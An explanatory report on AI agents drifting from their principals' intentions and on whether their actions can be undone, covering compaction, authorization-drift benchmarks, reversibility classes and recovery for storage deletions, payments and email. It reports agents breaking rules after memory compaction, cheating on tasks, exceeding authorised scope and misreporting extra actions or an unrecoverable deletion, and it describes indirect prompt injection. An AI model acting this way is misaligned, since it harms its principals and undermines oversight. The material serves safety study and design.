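# Irreversible actions taken by AI agents before drift is detected

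## How an AI agent acts, drifts and is stopped

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, call online services, change files and send messages. When its behaviour departs from what its principals (the people or organisation it works for) intended, it keeps acting until a person or a monitoring program notices and stops it. How much of the damage anyone can repair depends on how long that takes and what the agent did in the meantime. If an alarm sounds one minute after a bad file edit, someone can restore the old version, but the same alarm may come too late if the agent has sent a bank transfer to the wrong account.

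Chatbots rarely posed this problem, because a wrong answer had no effect until a person acted on it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the move from chatbots to products that write and run code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications. It warns that less human oversight leaves more room for an agent to misread what its user wants. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, now works on its own for longer.

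### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its context, the text that contains its instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier steps. It then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the values to run it with, such as a payment function with an account number and an amount. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold or harness, executes the call and adds the result to the context. The model reads the updated context and proposes the next call, and the loop continues until it has no more calls to propose or someone interrupts. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on long agent runs, describes the context as the agent's working state, which holds its observations, constraints and unfinished subgoals.

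A model affects the outside world only through the software that executes its tool calls. Engineers can therefore delay, simulate or refuse an action after the model has proposed it.

A person can also interrupt the loop. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes an agent's run as a sequence of four kinds of event: reasoning, actions, observations from the environment, and user interventions, which can arrive at any moment. In this design the software checks for an intervention after each event, so a correction that arrives during a tool call has to wait until the call ends.

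### Internal state and the state of the world

Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into its internal state and the state of the world. The internal state is the agent's context, including any beliefs and plans it contains, and anyone who controls the software can cut it back to an earlier point. The state of the world covers the changes the agent's actions have made outside, such as to files, bookings, messages and account balances. Only some of these actions can be undone. For example, deleting the last ten steps from an agent's context does not remove an email the agent sent from the recipient's inbox.

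They conclude from this that a better planner, a more capable model or a longer context window cannot help once the wrong action has gone through. Recovery then depends on whether the action's effect is reversible, compensable (a later action can offset it but not erase it) or irreversible, which is determined by the tools and their environment.

The internal state can also be wrong about the world. A model can only read so much text at once, so on long runs the software periodically has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original and continues from the summary. This is usually called compaction. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) found that, in summaries from one widely used method, 67.7% of the pending work listed had no source in anything the environment had returned. The summarising model had made up these plans, and the agent could not later tell them from established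 facts. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the failure traced back to an action that carried out a specific entry in a summary.

Compaction can also make it harder for an agent to tell whether its task is finished. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) held the task and the decision point fixed, varied only the form of the history, and sampled 24 next actions for each version. Agents given a summary instead of the full history more often kept acting when they should have stopped.

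### What counts as drift

Drift here means any departure of an agent's behaviour from what its principals intended, whether it builds up slowly or happens in a single step. Researchers mostly use the word more narrowly. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the tendency to deviate from an original objective. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for cases where a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the task, such as when an agent keeps searching after it has found what it needed. The broad sense suits the question of repair because the cause of a payment to the wrong account doesn't affect whether the money can be recovered, though some causes give more warning than others.

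**Gradual loss of instructions.** *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of an AI office assistant with a standing rule never to email anyone outside the company. When asked to send a draft contract to an external lawyer, it refuses. When its context later fills up, the software compacts the history into a summary that covers the task but omits the rule. Asked again, the agent sends the contract. In tests of this kind on seven models, no model broke a rule that was visible in its context, but after a single compaction they broke it in 30% of episodes.

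Results varied widely around the average, from 0% for one model to 59% for two others, and Chen used deliberately tight summaries, so milder settings should do less harm. But the evidence that omitting the rule causes violations looks solid. For one of the models, a summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and the same summary with the rule put back led to none. Rules in the system message, which the software preserved through compaction, did not decay.

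Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked the loss of rules over many compactions. Their agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted nearly two, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Later summaries build on earlier ones, and nothing restores a rule once it is lost.

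In 44 real coding sessions, compaction removed instructions about what to build 6.2% of the time, compared with 35.9% for instructions about how to work and 36.8% for instructions about what to leave alone. The agent's progress survives because it is saved in files that the agent can read again, whereas an instruction such as "don't touch that folder" usually exists only in the context. So compaction tends to preserve an agent's ability to act while removing some of the limits on its actions.

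Forgetting doesn't explain everything, though. In the same experiments by Salle and colleagues, the cheating began before the first compaction. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) also distinguishes between an intention that vanishes from later contexts and one that is still there but is no longer connected to the thing it concerns. In the second case, an agent might have "never touch the production database" in its context and still be wrong about which of two databases is the production one.

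Not all agents drift over a long run, but even those that stay on course alone can continue drift that began before they took over. Menon and colleagues had models manage a simulated stock portfolio for profit while messages pressed them to favour low-emission companies. Every model except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. When some of the same models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

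**Widening of scope.** The agent keeps to its goal but reaches for data, tools or tasks that nobody authorised, usually because they look helpful.

A user asks an agent to delete "the old customer database", two databases fit the description, and the agent guesses wrong. The agent's behavior doesn't deteriorate beforehand, so a monitor that looks for trends can't detect the mistake in advance, and the first wrong action may also be the most harmful.

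**Hijacking by planted text.** In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent reads while working, and the agent follows them. This can also happen in one step.

### Where in a run drift occurs

The most detailed evidence on timing concerns widening scope and comes from *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces 648 tasks in seven domains, including cloud administration, finance and office work. Permitted actions are enough to complete each task, but the agent also has several tempting options that go beyond what the user authorised. The tasks involve no attacker. A program checks every tool call against a list of unauthorised ones, and a separate language model judges whether the agent completed the task. The paper places each violation on a scale from 0, the agent's first tool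 call, to 1, its last action.

| Kind of drift | What the agent does | Where it peaks in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reads information beyond the permitted data | 0.2–0.5 |
| Scope | Goes beyond the requested objective | 0.6–0.8 |
| Time | Stores things or plans follow-ups beyond the task | 0.6–0.8 |
| Tool | Uses tools beyond the permitted capabilities | after 0.7 |

In one of the tasks, for example, a user asks the agent to create a scheduling poll, close it once four people have voted, and report the winning time. This takes only three tool calls. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did all of this and took three further actions, including sending calendar invitations that the user hadn't asked for. Its closing message listed the invitations as completed work, so a user who reads only that message learns about them after they have gone out.

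Reading too many records is a privacy problem, but it doesn't change them. The later kinds of drift include sending, posting and scheduling, which change things outside the agent. If the pattern holds beyond the benchmark, the actions that most need undoing tend to come near the end of a run, when there is little time left to catch them before the agent finishes.

Cao and colleagues planted the temptations in the replies to permitted calls, so an agent could drift only after at least one compliant step. The permitted paths were also short, at two to five calls. In a run of six calls, positions 0.3 and 0.7 are only two calls apart, and it is unclear whether the same order would appear in a run of several hundred.

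Models that completed over 90% of the benchmark's tasks drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. The benchmark is a stress test in which every task contains bait, and its designers say it does not estimate how common drift is in ordinary use. The drift was mostly avoidable, since at least one run succeeded without any violation for 86% of the tasks.

There is little evidence on much longer runs. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. These numbers come from a single independent researcher's simulation of 847 workflows. They reflect what he built into the simulation rather than observations of deployed agents, so they shouldn't be used to set a monitoring schedule.

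### From onset to repair

Six points mark the course of an incident. The example is an invented one, an agent that pays one supplier invoice every minute.

| Point | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The first action that departs from the intended behaviour | 10:00, the agent pays an invoice to a wrong account |
| Action | Each departing tool call that the software executes, from the onset on | One wrong payment a minute |
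| Effect | The change outside the agent's own memory | The bank moves the money, seconds after each call |
| Alarm | A person or program notices the departure | 10:12, a monitoring program flags the account |
| Stop | The agent can take no further action | 10:15, an employee revokes its access |
| Repair | Someone begins to reverse or offset the effects | 10:40, the firm asks the bank to recall the payments |

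The detection delay runs from onset to alarm, here 12 minutes. The response time runs from alarm to stop, here 3 minutes. Together they make up the exposure time, during which the agent can go on doing damage:

exposure time = detection delay + response time = 12 + 3 = 15 minutes

By 10:15 the agent has made 15 wrong payments, 12 before the alarm and 3 while the employee was responding. A faster detector would have reduced the number made before the alarm, but the agent would still have made three more during the three-minute response. Counting actions is often more informative than counting minutes, because an agent that made ten payments a minute would make ten times as many wrong payments in the same exposure time.

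The cause of drift may come before the drift itself. In the example from Chen, the compaction drops the rule against outside email, but the agent does not drift until it sends the contract. Before then, a check that compared the summary with the original rules could catch the missing rule while there was still nothing to repair. If the drift comes from a wrong guess, there may be no time for such a check.

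Stopping an agent prevents new actions but does not necessarily halt effects already under way. One temptation in the scheduling task was to set up an automatic reminder for a later date. No model did, but if one had, the reminder would have gone out even if someone had shut the agent down a minute after the call. Similarly, someone has to cancel a queued bank payment or a scheduled server job separately, before it goes through.

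## What makes an action irreversible

The simplest definition comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal. An action is reversible if further actions can return the world to the state it was in before. Knowing which actions are reversible helps with planning because a reversible action can't lead to a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached.

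*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) divides reversible actions with uncertain outcomes into those that might be undone and those that can always be undone. Its example is airing a room by opening a door and a window. The draught may break the window when someone closes it, and no available action repairs glass, so airing the room is only weakly reversible. If shutting the door first removes the draught, the action becomes strongly reversible. By the same logic, sending an email is weakly reversible if the service can recall the message only until the recipient opens it.

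Med and colleagues also define reversibility relative to a set of starting states, so the same action can be reversible in one situation and not in another. Reversibility is harder to determine for action templates, such as "delete file X" for any X, than for single actions. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) found that some of the problems templates raise are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them in every case.

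### Three requirements for exact restoration

Suppose an agent overwrites a customer's delivery address with a wrong one. A planner would call this reversible, since writing the old address back restores the record. In practice, someone has to know the old address, have permission to edit the record, and act before the parcel leaves. The correction may also take staff time or incur a fee. If the courier has already collected the parcel with the wrong label, correcting the record doesn't bring it back.

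Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn several of these conditions into a test for tool calls. Exact restoration requires:

- a full record of the prior state, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action
- existing authority to write that state back, without another person's intervention
- no outside party who has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

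An audit log might contain the old address without giving anyone the power to restore it, and having the log doesn't bring back a courier who has already left.

An effect is reversible if someone has the authority and records needed to restore the prior state exactly. It is compensable if a later action can offset it well enough that the principals accept what remains. Otherwise, it is irreversible. Timing also matters because many services allow reversal only for a limited time.

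No action returns every detail of the world to its earlier state, so whoever calls an action reversible has to decide which details count. When Waghmare and Sufi tested Git, a program that tracks versions of files, they compared the files and the state of the branch but ignored internal logs and timestamps.

### Five classes of tool call

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

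| Class | Criterion | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Reading rows from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | The call meets all three requirements | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded cost | Creating a database table whose removal leaves a small trace | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
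| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Changing who can access a system | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the consequence | Sending a confidential document to an outsider | Never act without explicit authorisation |

A call with several effects takes the class of its worst one. Saving a file is R1 if a copy exists, but if saving also publishes the file to a website, the call is R4. Calls that the system doesn't recognise default to R4.

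The class can also depend on the values the agent passes to a tool. A database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that changes something, so Waghmare and Sufi don't accept SELECT as proof that a command is R0.

R3 is the least uniform class. It includes all changes to access, even those an administrator can reverse in seconds, as well as actions whose recovery needs unbounded effort. Waghmare and Sufi list this mixture among the limitations of their scheme.

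### Hard cases

If an agent publishes an unreleased price list and deletes the post a minute later, the website looks as it did before, but anyone who read the post still knows the prices. Waghmare and Sufi put publishing in R4 even when the service allows deletion. Nobody may have opened the post, but the agent has to classify the action before publishing, when nobody can know whether the post will be read.

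Incidental notifications are harder to classify. Editing a shared calendar entry may send an email to every guest, and once they have read it, that can't be undone. The scheme's current convention is to classify such a change by the edit, not the notification. A reviewer who counted every notification would rate such tools higher, and Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

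A refund returns the same amount to the buyer, but the buyer was without the money in the meantime, and the payment processor may keep its fee. A refund makes a payment compensable if the principals accept these losses and any remaining losses have a known limit. If the missing money caused the buyer to default on a loan, the refund doesn't cover the consequences.

In the database SQLite, Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatically numbered rows and then dropped (deleted) it, which left behind an empty internal table that SQLite uses for numbering. Few people would object to that leftover, so creating the table counts as compensable. In another test, a new row was added before the drop. The drop returned the database to its exact starting state but destroyed the new row. Undoing an action can therefore cause damage if other people have kept working.

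Suppose an agent deletes a disk that holds a database and its only backup. A check before the deletion would have found a full, accessible copy, but the deletion destroys that copy too, so a backup counts only if it survives the action. If the hosting company keeps its own copies, its staff may still recover the data. The deletion is then R3 for the customer, who depends on someone else's help.

Whether an action can be undone can depend on the circumstances as well as the tool. A Git commit saves a version of a project, and Waghmare and Sufi's registry of tools lists it as R1. The documented undo command restored everything they measured after an ordinary commit. When the commit completed a pending merge of two versions, the same command lost the markers Git uses to track the merge. Closing a browser tab was even less predictable. Reopening the tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text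 box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and a draft in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. The test set-ups also differed in other ways, so the browser may not be the cause, but a single label for "close tab" would be wrong in some of these cases.

### The reversibility of a whole task

Zhai and colleagues use four simpler classes: reversible, compensable, irreversible and idempotent. They call an action idempotent if it leaves the world unchanged, as reading a file does. This name can be confusing, because in computing an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and their formal condition is the same. Deleting a file also meets this condition, although the first deletion may destroy the only copy.

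The two schemes disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi treat deliberate delivery to an outsider as R4. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not a leaked contract. Since a label on an email tool has to cover every message the tool might send, R4 seems the safer default. Zhai and colleagues also have no equivalent of R3, and their definition of a reversible action requires an exact inverse but does not address who has permission to perform it.

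They use their classes to calculate a reversibility ratio for a task T:

ρ(T) = number of available tools that are idempotent or reversible / number of available tools

Suppose an agent has eight tools. Five read files, one edits files that have a version history, one sends email and one makes payments. The first six are idempotent or reversible, so the share of such tools is 6/8 = 0.75. Anyone can calculate this share before the agent starts, and can raise it by removing the email or payment tool or by giving either one an undo function.

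The ratio counts tools, though, not how often an agent uses them. Zhai and colleagues conclude from it that a run of n actions contains on average at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs, which would be ten for a ratio of 0.75 and a run of 40 actions. This follows only if the email and payment tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's actions as they do of its toolset. A run of 40 actions could include just one such action, if the agent reads 39 files and sends one email, or 40, if it only makes payments. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how many irreversible effects an agent will have produced by the time someone stops it.

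### Irreversible and severe

Some irreversible actions are harmless or even the point of the task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Conversely, locking every employee out of their email is easy to undo but could lose a company a day's work. Waghmare and Sufi therefore assess severity separately from reversibility, and they point out that even a compensable action can harm people before the compensation arrives.

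Krakovna and colleagues ran into this difference in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They wanted to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent disrupted its surroundings unnecessarily. One candidate was unreachability:

unreachability = 1 − R(current state; baseline state)

Here R is the reachability of one state from another. In its simplest form, R is the highest probability the agent can achieve of ever getting from one to the other. The baseline is a comparison state, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. Any action that makes it impossible to return to the baseline receives the maximum penalty of 1. Breaking one vase is therefore penalized as much as breaking a hundred, and an agent that has broken one has no reason to avoid breaking the rest.

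Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline, and averages these losses. The difference shows up in an invented world with two vases, each intact or broken, which makes four possible states. The agent can break vases but not mend them, and both are intact in the baseline.

| Current state | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability penalty |
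|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| One broken | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both broken | 1 of 4 | 1 | 0.75 |

Breaking the second vase now adds to the penalty. But someone still has to judge how bad each loss is, because the measure counts lost possibilities without weighting them by value. Breaking a museum piece would score the same as breaking a jam jar.

The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, and an agent is penalised whenever that state becomes unreachable, the agent has a reason to prevent irreversible changes it wouldn't have caused. In one simulation, such an agent took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. A definition meant for an agent's mistakes must therefore cover only the effects of the agent's own actions.

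### What the agent believes

An agent can only estimate whether an action can be undone. If it wrongly believes that an action is reversible, it may go ahead and cause a permanent loss. Wrongly believing that an action is irreversible leads to unnecessary requests for approval, or to nobody attempting a recovery that was possible.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to learn this estimate from experience. Each robot learned one policy (a rule for choosing actions) for its task and another for returning to the start. In the simplest version, the return policy estimates the probability that a reset will succeed after a proposed action. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the software blocks the action and the return policy takes over. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced resets from outside by 78% without increasing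 the number of steps needed to solve the task.

Leave No Trace (Eysenbach et al., 2017) counts a state as irreversible if the return policy, which is trained to bring the agent back to its starting state, fails after a set number of attempts. Every truly irreversible state meets this condition, but so do some states from which a better policy could have returned. The method blocks an action when the agent's estimated ability to return afterwards falls below a threshold. Because these estimates can be poor in unfamiliar situations, the paper trains several estimators and compares rules for combining them. The most cautious rule blocks an action if any one estimate is below the threshold.

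Other methods infer reversibility from the order of events. *Learning to Undo* (2025) uses a statistic called precedence, which Grinsztajn proposed earlier. It measures how often the state after an action comes later in the observed runs than the state before it. A value near 1 suggests the action is irreversible, and a value near 0.5 means the two states occur in either order. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) instead uses a learned quantity that tends to rise when a change is hard to reverse and stays level when it isn't. Precedence depends on what the agents in the data did. If they never closed a support ticket that they could have closed, opening one would look irreversible.

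*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-written rules instead of experience to judge whether an agent's tool call can be undone. Before a call that would change something, the program looks for a sequence of tools that would undo it and scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores high, a partial remedy such as a cancellation with a fee scores lower, and an irreversible step scores 0. The sequence as a whole gets the score of its lowest step. If two steps score 0.95 and 0.6, the sequence gets 0.6, which is below the threshold of 0.80, so the program blocks the call.

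Kang and colleagues describe the sequence as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed. The version they tested checks the current state without fully simulating the state after the action, so it could miss that the action would destroy a backup. In customer-service simulations, letting the program block calls improved the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain, though the score doesn't measure how much harm this prevented.

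### How far the labels agree

Many agents get their information about tools from labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and a post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes four optional hints that a tool's provider can set:

- whether the tool only reads
- whether its changes can be destructive
- whether repeating a call is safe
- whether it deals with an open world of outside parties.

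If the hints are missing, software should assume the riskiest value for each. The provider may also be wrong or lying, and the protocol doesn't prevent a tool marked read-only from deleting files. The project therefore advises developers to base safety guarantees on stronger controls, such as sandboxing.

Even accurate hints about a tool don't show whether its actions can be reversed. According to the Model Context Protocol's developer documentation, a tool that makes only additive changes is not destructive. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so a provider can truthfully mark an email tool as non-destructive even though nobody can take the message back.

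Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own registry, in which they classified 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They put 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4, which is 57% of the 203 tools that change something. The classifications are draft judgments made with AI assistance, and the counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool.

For the comparison, the hints were translated into classes. A tool that wasn't read-only became R4 if it dealt with the outside world. Otherwise it became R3 if it could be destructive and R1 if it couldn't. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 got a different class from the one in the registry. The hints gave the stricter class for 85 of them and the more lenient one for 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because the hints can't express compensation, so all 13 comparable R2 tools differed.

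If approval is required for tools rated R2 or higher, the hints and the registry would disagree on whether an agent has to ask before using 61 tools. For 20 of them, the registry's rating would require approval, but the hints would let the agent proceed. Ten of these 20 carry a read-only hint, although the registry rates them R4.

Sufi, one of the registry's two authors, reviewed its classes for 150 of the tools. He left two unrated for lack of evidence. Of his other 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The review was not an independent check, and he made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's proposals in batches.

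Most of the agreement was at the two ends of the scale. The ratings matched for 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but for only 17 of the 80 rated tools in between. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overstates the disagreement across the whole registry. The ratings would match for about 74% of tools if weighted by the registry's mix of classes.

The result for R1 is more worrying, because in this class an agent may change something first and tell someone later. Of the 31 tools that the registry listed as exactly restorable, the review left one in R1 and moved the other 30 to a higher class. Disagreements across the review included different assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change, who could perform the recovery, and whether to allow for possible failures. The answers depend on where and how someone uses a tool, so its name isn't enough to determine them.

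## How deletions, payments, messages and deployments can be undone

Most of an agent's actions take effect inside services that other people run, such as a storage provider, a bank or a mail server. The operator of each service decides whether to keep the old state, how long to keep it, and who may restore it, so a mistaken deletion may be reversible for 90 days while a mistaken payment can become final within seconds.

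### Deletions

A storage service can respond to a delete command by erasing the data, or by marking it as deleted and hiding it. Amazon's S3 does either, depending on how the owner has set up the bucket (S3's term for a container of files). AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* says that a plain DELETE request can't permanently delete anything when versioning is on. S3 puts a delete marker on top of the file, and anyone who then requests the file gets a "not found" error, though the data is still there. Overwriting a file also leaves the previous version in the bucket, according to AWS's *How S3 Versioning works*.

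If the owner has suspended versioning, the outcome depends on the file. Files stored during the suspension have the version ID "null", and according to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*, a plain DELETE removes a null version.

| Bucket and file | What a plain DELETE does | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Versioning on | Adds a delete marker | Remove the marker |
| Versioning suspended, file has an ordinary version ID | Adds a delete marker | Remove the marker |
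| Versioning suspended, version ID is "null" | Erases that version | Only from a separate copy |
| Versioning never on | Erases the file | Only from a separate copy |

The same request can be reversed exactly in the first row, but in the last row it is irreversible unless a separate copy exists. The request doesn't show which row applies, so an agent has to check the bucket's settings before sending it.

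A delete request in S3 that includes a version ID permanently erases that version, even with versioning on. The S3 website makes a person type "permanently delete" first, but an agent would normally use the command line or a program, and AWS's examples for those have no such step. One example, a Python function for erasing every version of a file, matches every file whose name begins with the name it is given. If an agent ran it on "report", it would also erase every version of "report-final".

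In a versioned Amazon S3 bucket, a user undoes a plain deletion by deleting the delete marker. The marker is itself a version, so the instructions in AWS's *Managing delete markers* have the user confirm with "permanently delete", the same words used to delete any other version. An agent with permission to undo its deletions this way can therefore usually make them permanent too. The bucket owner can reserve that permission for people or turn on Object Lock, which, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning*, blocks permanent deletion while a retention period or legal hold applies.

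Google's storage service keeps deleted files for seven days by default, according to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*, and anyone with the right permission can restore them during that time. The owner can extend the period to as much as 90 days or turn soft delete off. Nobody can erase a deleted file before the period ends, and later policy changes don't affect files already deleted, so an agent can't shorten the window by turning soft delete off after deleting a file. But if the agent turns it off first and deletes the file once the change has taken effect, which can take 30 seconds, the deletion is permanent.

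Restoring the data also takes time. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* puts the speed at about 10 million files an hour. At that rate, a billion files would take 100 of the 168 hours in a seven-day window, leaving 68 hours to notice the deletion and start the restoration. Google advises a longer window for very large buckets. The restored files have new creation dates, and soft delete can't bring back the access rules on some folders.

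Soft delete can't restore anything from a deleted Google Cloud project, so it doesn't help if the agent deletes the whole project that contains the bucket. Google recommends restricting who can delete the project, or keeping a backup of important data in a different project, where the same deletion can't affect it.

Whoever deletes a database on RDS, Amazon's database service, chooses whether to take a final snapshot and whether to keep the automatic backups, according to AWS's *Deleting a DB instance*. AWS notes that these backups eventually expire, but a final snapshot doesn't. If an agent declines both, there may still be snapshots that someone took by hand earlier, or backups in another region. If there are none, AWS support might be able to recover the database for up to six days after the deletion request. Restoring from an older backup loses whatever customers have entered since it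 was made.

A replica, a live second copy of a database, can't replace a backup, because if an agent deletes customer records from the original, the replica copies the deletion. The data does survive if someone deletes the whole original database, because RDS turns a replica in the same region into an independent database. RDS also offers deletion protection, which is on by default for databases created through its website, but anyone who can change the database's settings can turn it off without interrupting service.

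People also have to know that they can undo the deletion. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) reports that an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a database in 2025, then wrongly told the user that nobody could restore it. In the same article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends leaving critical tasks such as database updates to a fixed script. The script can save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact inverse operation, so recovery doesn't depend on the agent's account of what it did.

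### Payments

A card payment has two stages. At authorization, the bank that issued the card approves the amount and sets it aside. At settlement, often a day or more later, the money moves to the seller. Before settlement, the seller can cancel the payment and the buyer never pays. After settlement, a refund is a new payment from the seller to the buyer, and the seller has to agree to make it.

If the seller refuses, the cardholder can dispute the charge. Regulation Z, the US rule on consumer credit, gives cardholders 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to report a billing error. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the card issuer generally reimburses the cardholder first for unauthorized charges. The issuer can then pass the loss on to the seller through a chargeback, unless the seller has sufficient evidence that the payment was properly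 authorized and authenticated. By then, the seller may already have shipped the goods.

This procedure suits an agent's mistakes poorly because the customer gave the agent the means to pay. For electronic transfers from US consumer accounts, the law presumes that a payment is authorized if the consumer gave the agent payment credentials. This holds even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). A credit card payment is authorized if whoever started it had actual, implied or apparent authority. According to Mondaq's reprint of the Goodwin alert, this standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority. If an agent buys the wrong laptop, its owner may therefore have no claim for an unauthorized payment and have to rely on the seller's returns policy.

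Goodwin considers it largely settled that people who give their credentials to a human or an AI are responsible for what follows, unless the bank breached its own security procedures or had received notice that the customer had revoked permission. Whoever shuts down a drifting agent should therefore notify the bank immediately and cut off the agent's access.

The rules for disputing payments made by AI agents are unsettled. Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells software for payment disputes, describes the authority test for credit cards as untested for agents. As of November 2026, it had found no rule or guidance on agents from the US consumer finance regulator. The British Treasury has opened a consultation on the subject. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* predicts that card networks' private rules will determine how agents' payments are disputed long before courts or legislatures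 do. Those rules could favour the buyer. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how a seller can prove that the cardholder authorized a payment that an agent started, and a seller who can't may have to bear the loss.

There are usually fewer ways to reverse a bank transfer. Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's system for large payments, carries single transfers of just under $10 billion, and Forvis Mazars' *Federal Reserve Banks Payment System Updates* (2025) describes its transfers as immediate, final and irrevocable. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, runs around the clock. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), the credit to the receiving bank is "final and irrevocable when made". The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) then require that bank to make the money available to its customer within a few seconds.

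The FedNow rule lets the receiving bank rely on the account number alone, even if the payment order names a different person, as long as the bank doesn't know about the mismatch. If an agent gets a digit wrong and the resulting number belongs to someone else, the payment can go through without an error message. A sender normally can't date an order for a later day, so any hold has to happen before the order enters FedNow.

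A receiving bank can ask for more time before accepting an instant payment only if it has reasonable cause to believe the recipient isn't entitled to the money, for example because it suspects fraud. If an agent pays the wrong one of two legitimate suppliers, the bank has no such cause.

The rule also sets periods of 60 days and one year that limit how long a sender has to report an unauthorized or wrongly executed order, or to object to a debit. If the bank did what the agent instructed, neither period gives the payer a right to cancel. The payer's bank can request the money back, and the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2024) list the return request and the returned payment as separate messages. There may also be a legal claim to recover money paid by mistake. According to CUInsight's *Fed finalizes rule to govern fund transfers over its FedNow Service*, the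 Federal Reserve Board has acknowledged that irrevocable, real-time payments can make fraud harder to detect and prevent.

Instant euro transfers have similar rules. Banks must execute them within ten seconds, and the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) notes that the 2025 rulebook allows only one recall per transfer. A group of French payment providers proposed a procedure for recipients to return the money. The European Payments Council's *Response template SCT Inst 2024 scheme change management cycle* (2024) replies that this would change the transfer's legal nature. The transfer is final once the money reaches the recipient's account, and sending it back requires a new transaction.

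The European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper SCT and SCT Inst scheme rulebooks* (2025) distinguishes a recall from a request for recall by the payer. The other side must agree to a recall, so starting one doesn't guarantee that the money comes back. The Council says that the SCT Inst scheme for instant transfers no longer has a maximum amount, but that banks can set their own limits. A company that lets an agent make these transfers should ask its bank for a low limit, since it may not recover anything the agent sends.

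People who send cryptocurrency often have no bank to ask for a reversal. When the network isn't congested, a Bitcoin transfer takes about ten minutes on average to be included in a block. Until then, the sender may be able to replace it with another transfer that pays a higher fee. Once several more blocks have followed, nobody can reverse the transfer in practice, and only someone who controls the receiving address can send the money back. The issuers of some dollar-backed tokens can freeze them at a given address, which stops the recipient from spending them but doesn't by itself repay the sender.

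### Messages

An email in the drafts folder affects nobody, and its author can change or delete it. Sending it to a customer discloses its contents, which Waghmare and Sufi class as irreversible. With delayed sending, the mail service accepts the command to send but holds the message in a queue, so the message never leaves if someone cancels in time.

Gmail can delay an outgoing message by up to 30 seconds, which is long enough for a person who spots a typo but too short for a monitoring program that takes several minutes to raise an alarm. A rule in the classic version of Microsoft Outlook can hold outgoing mail for up to two hours. The longer delay leaves time to catch more mistakes, but it is impractical for an agent that has to answer customers quickly.

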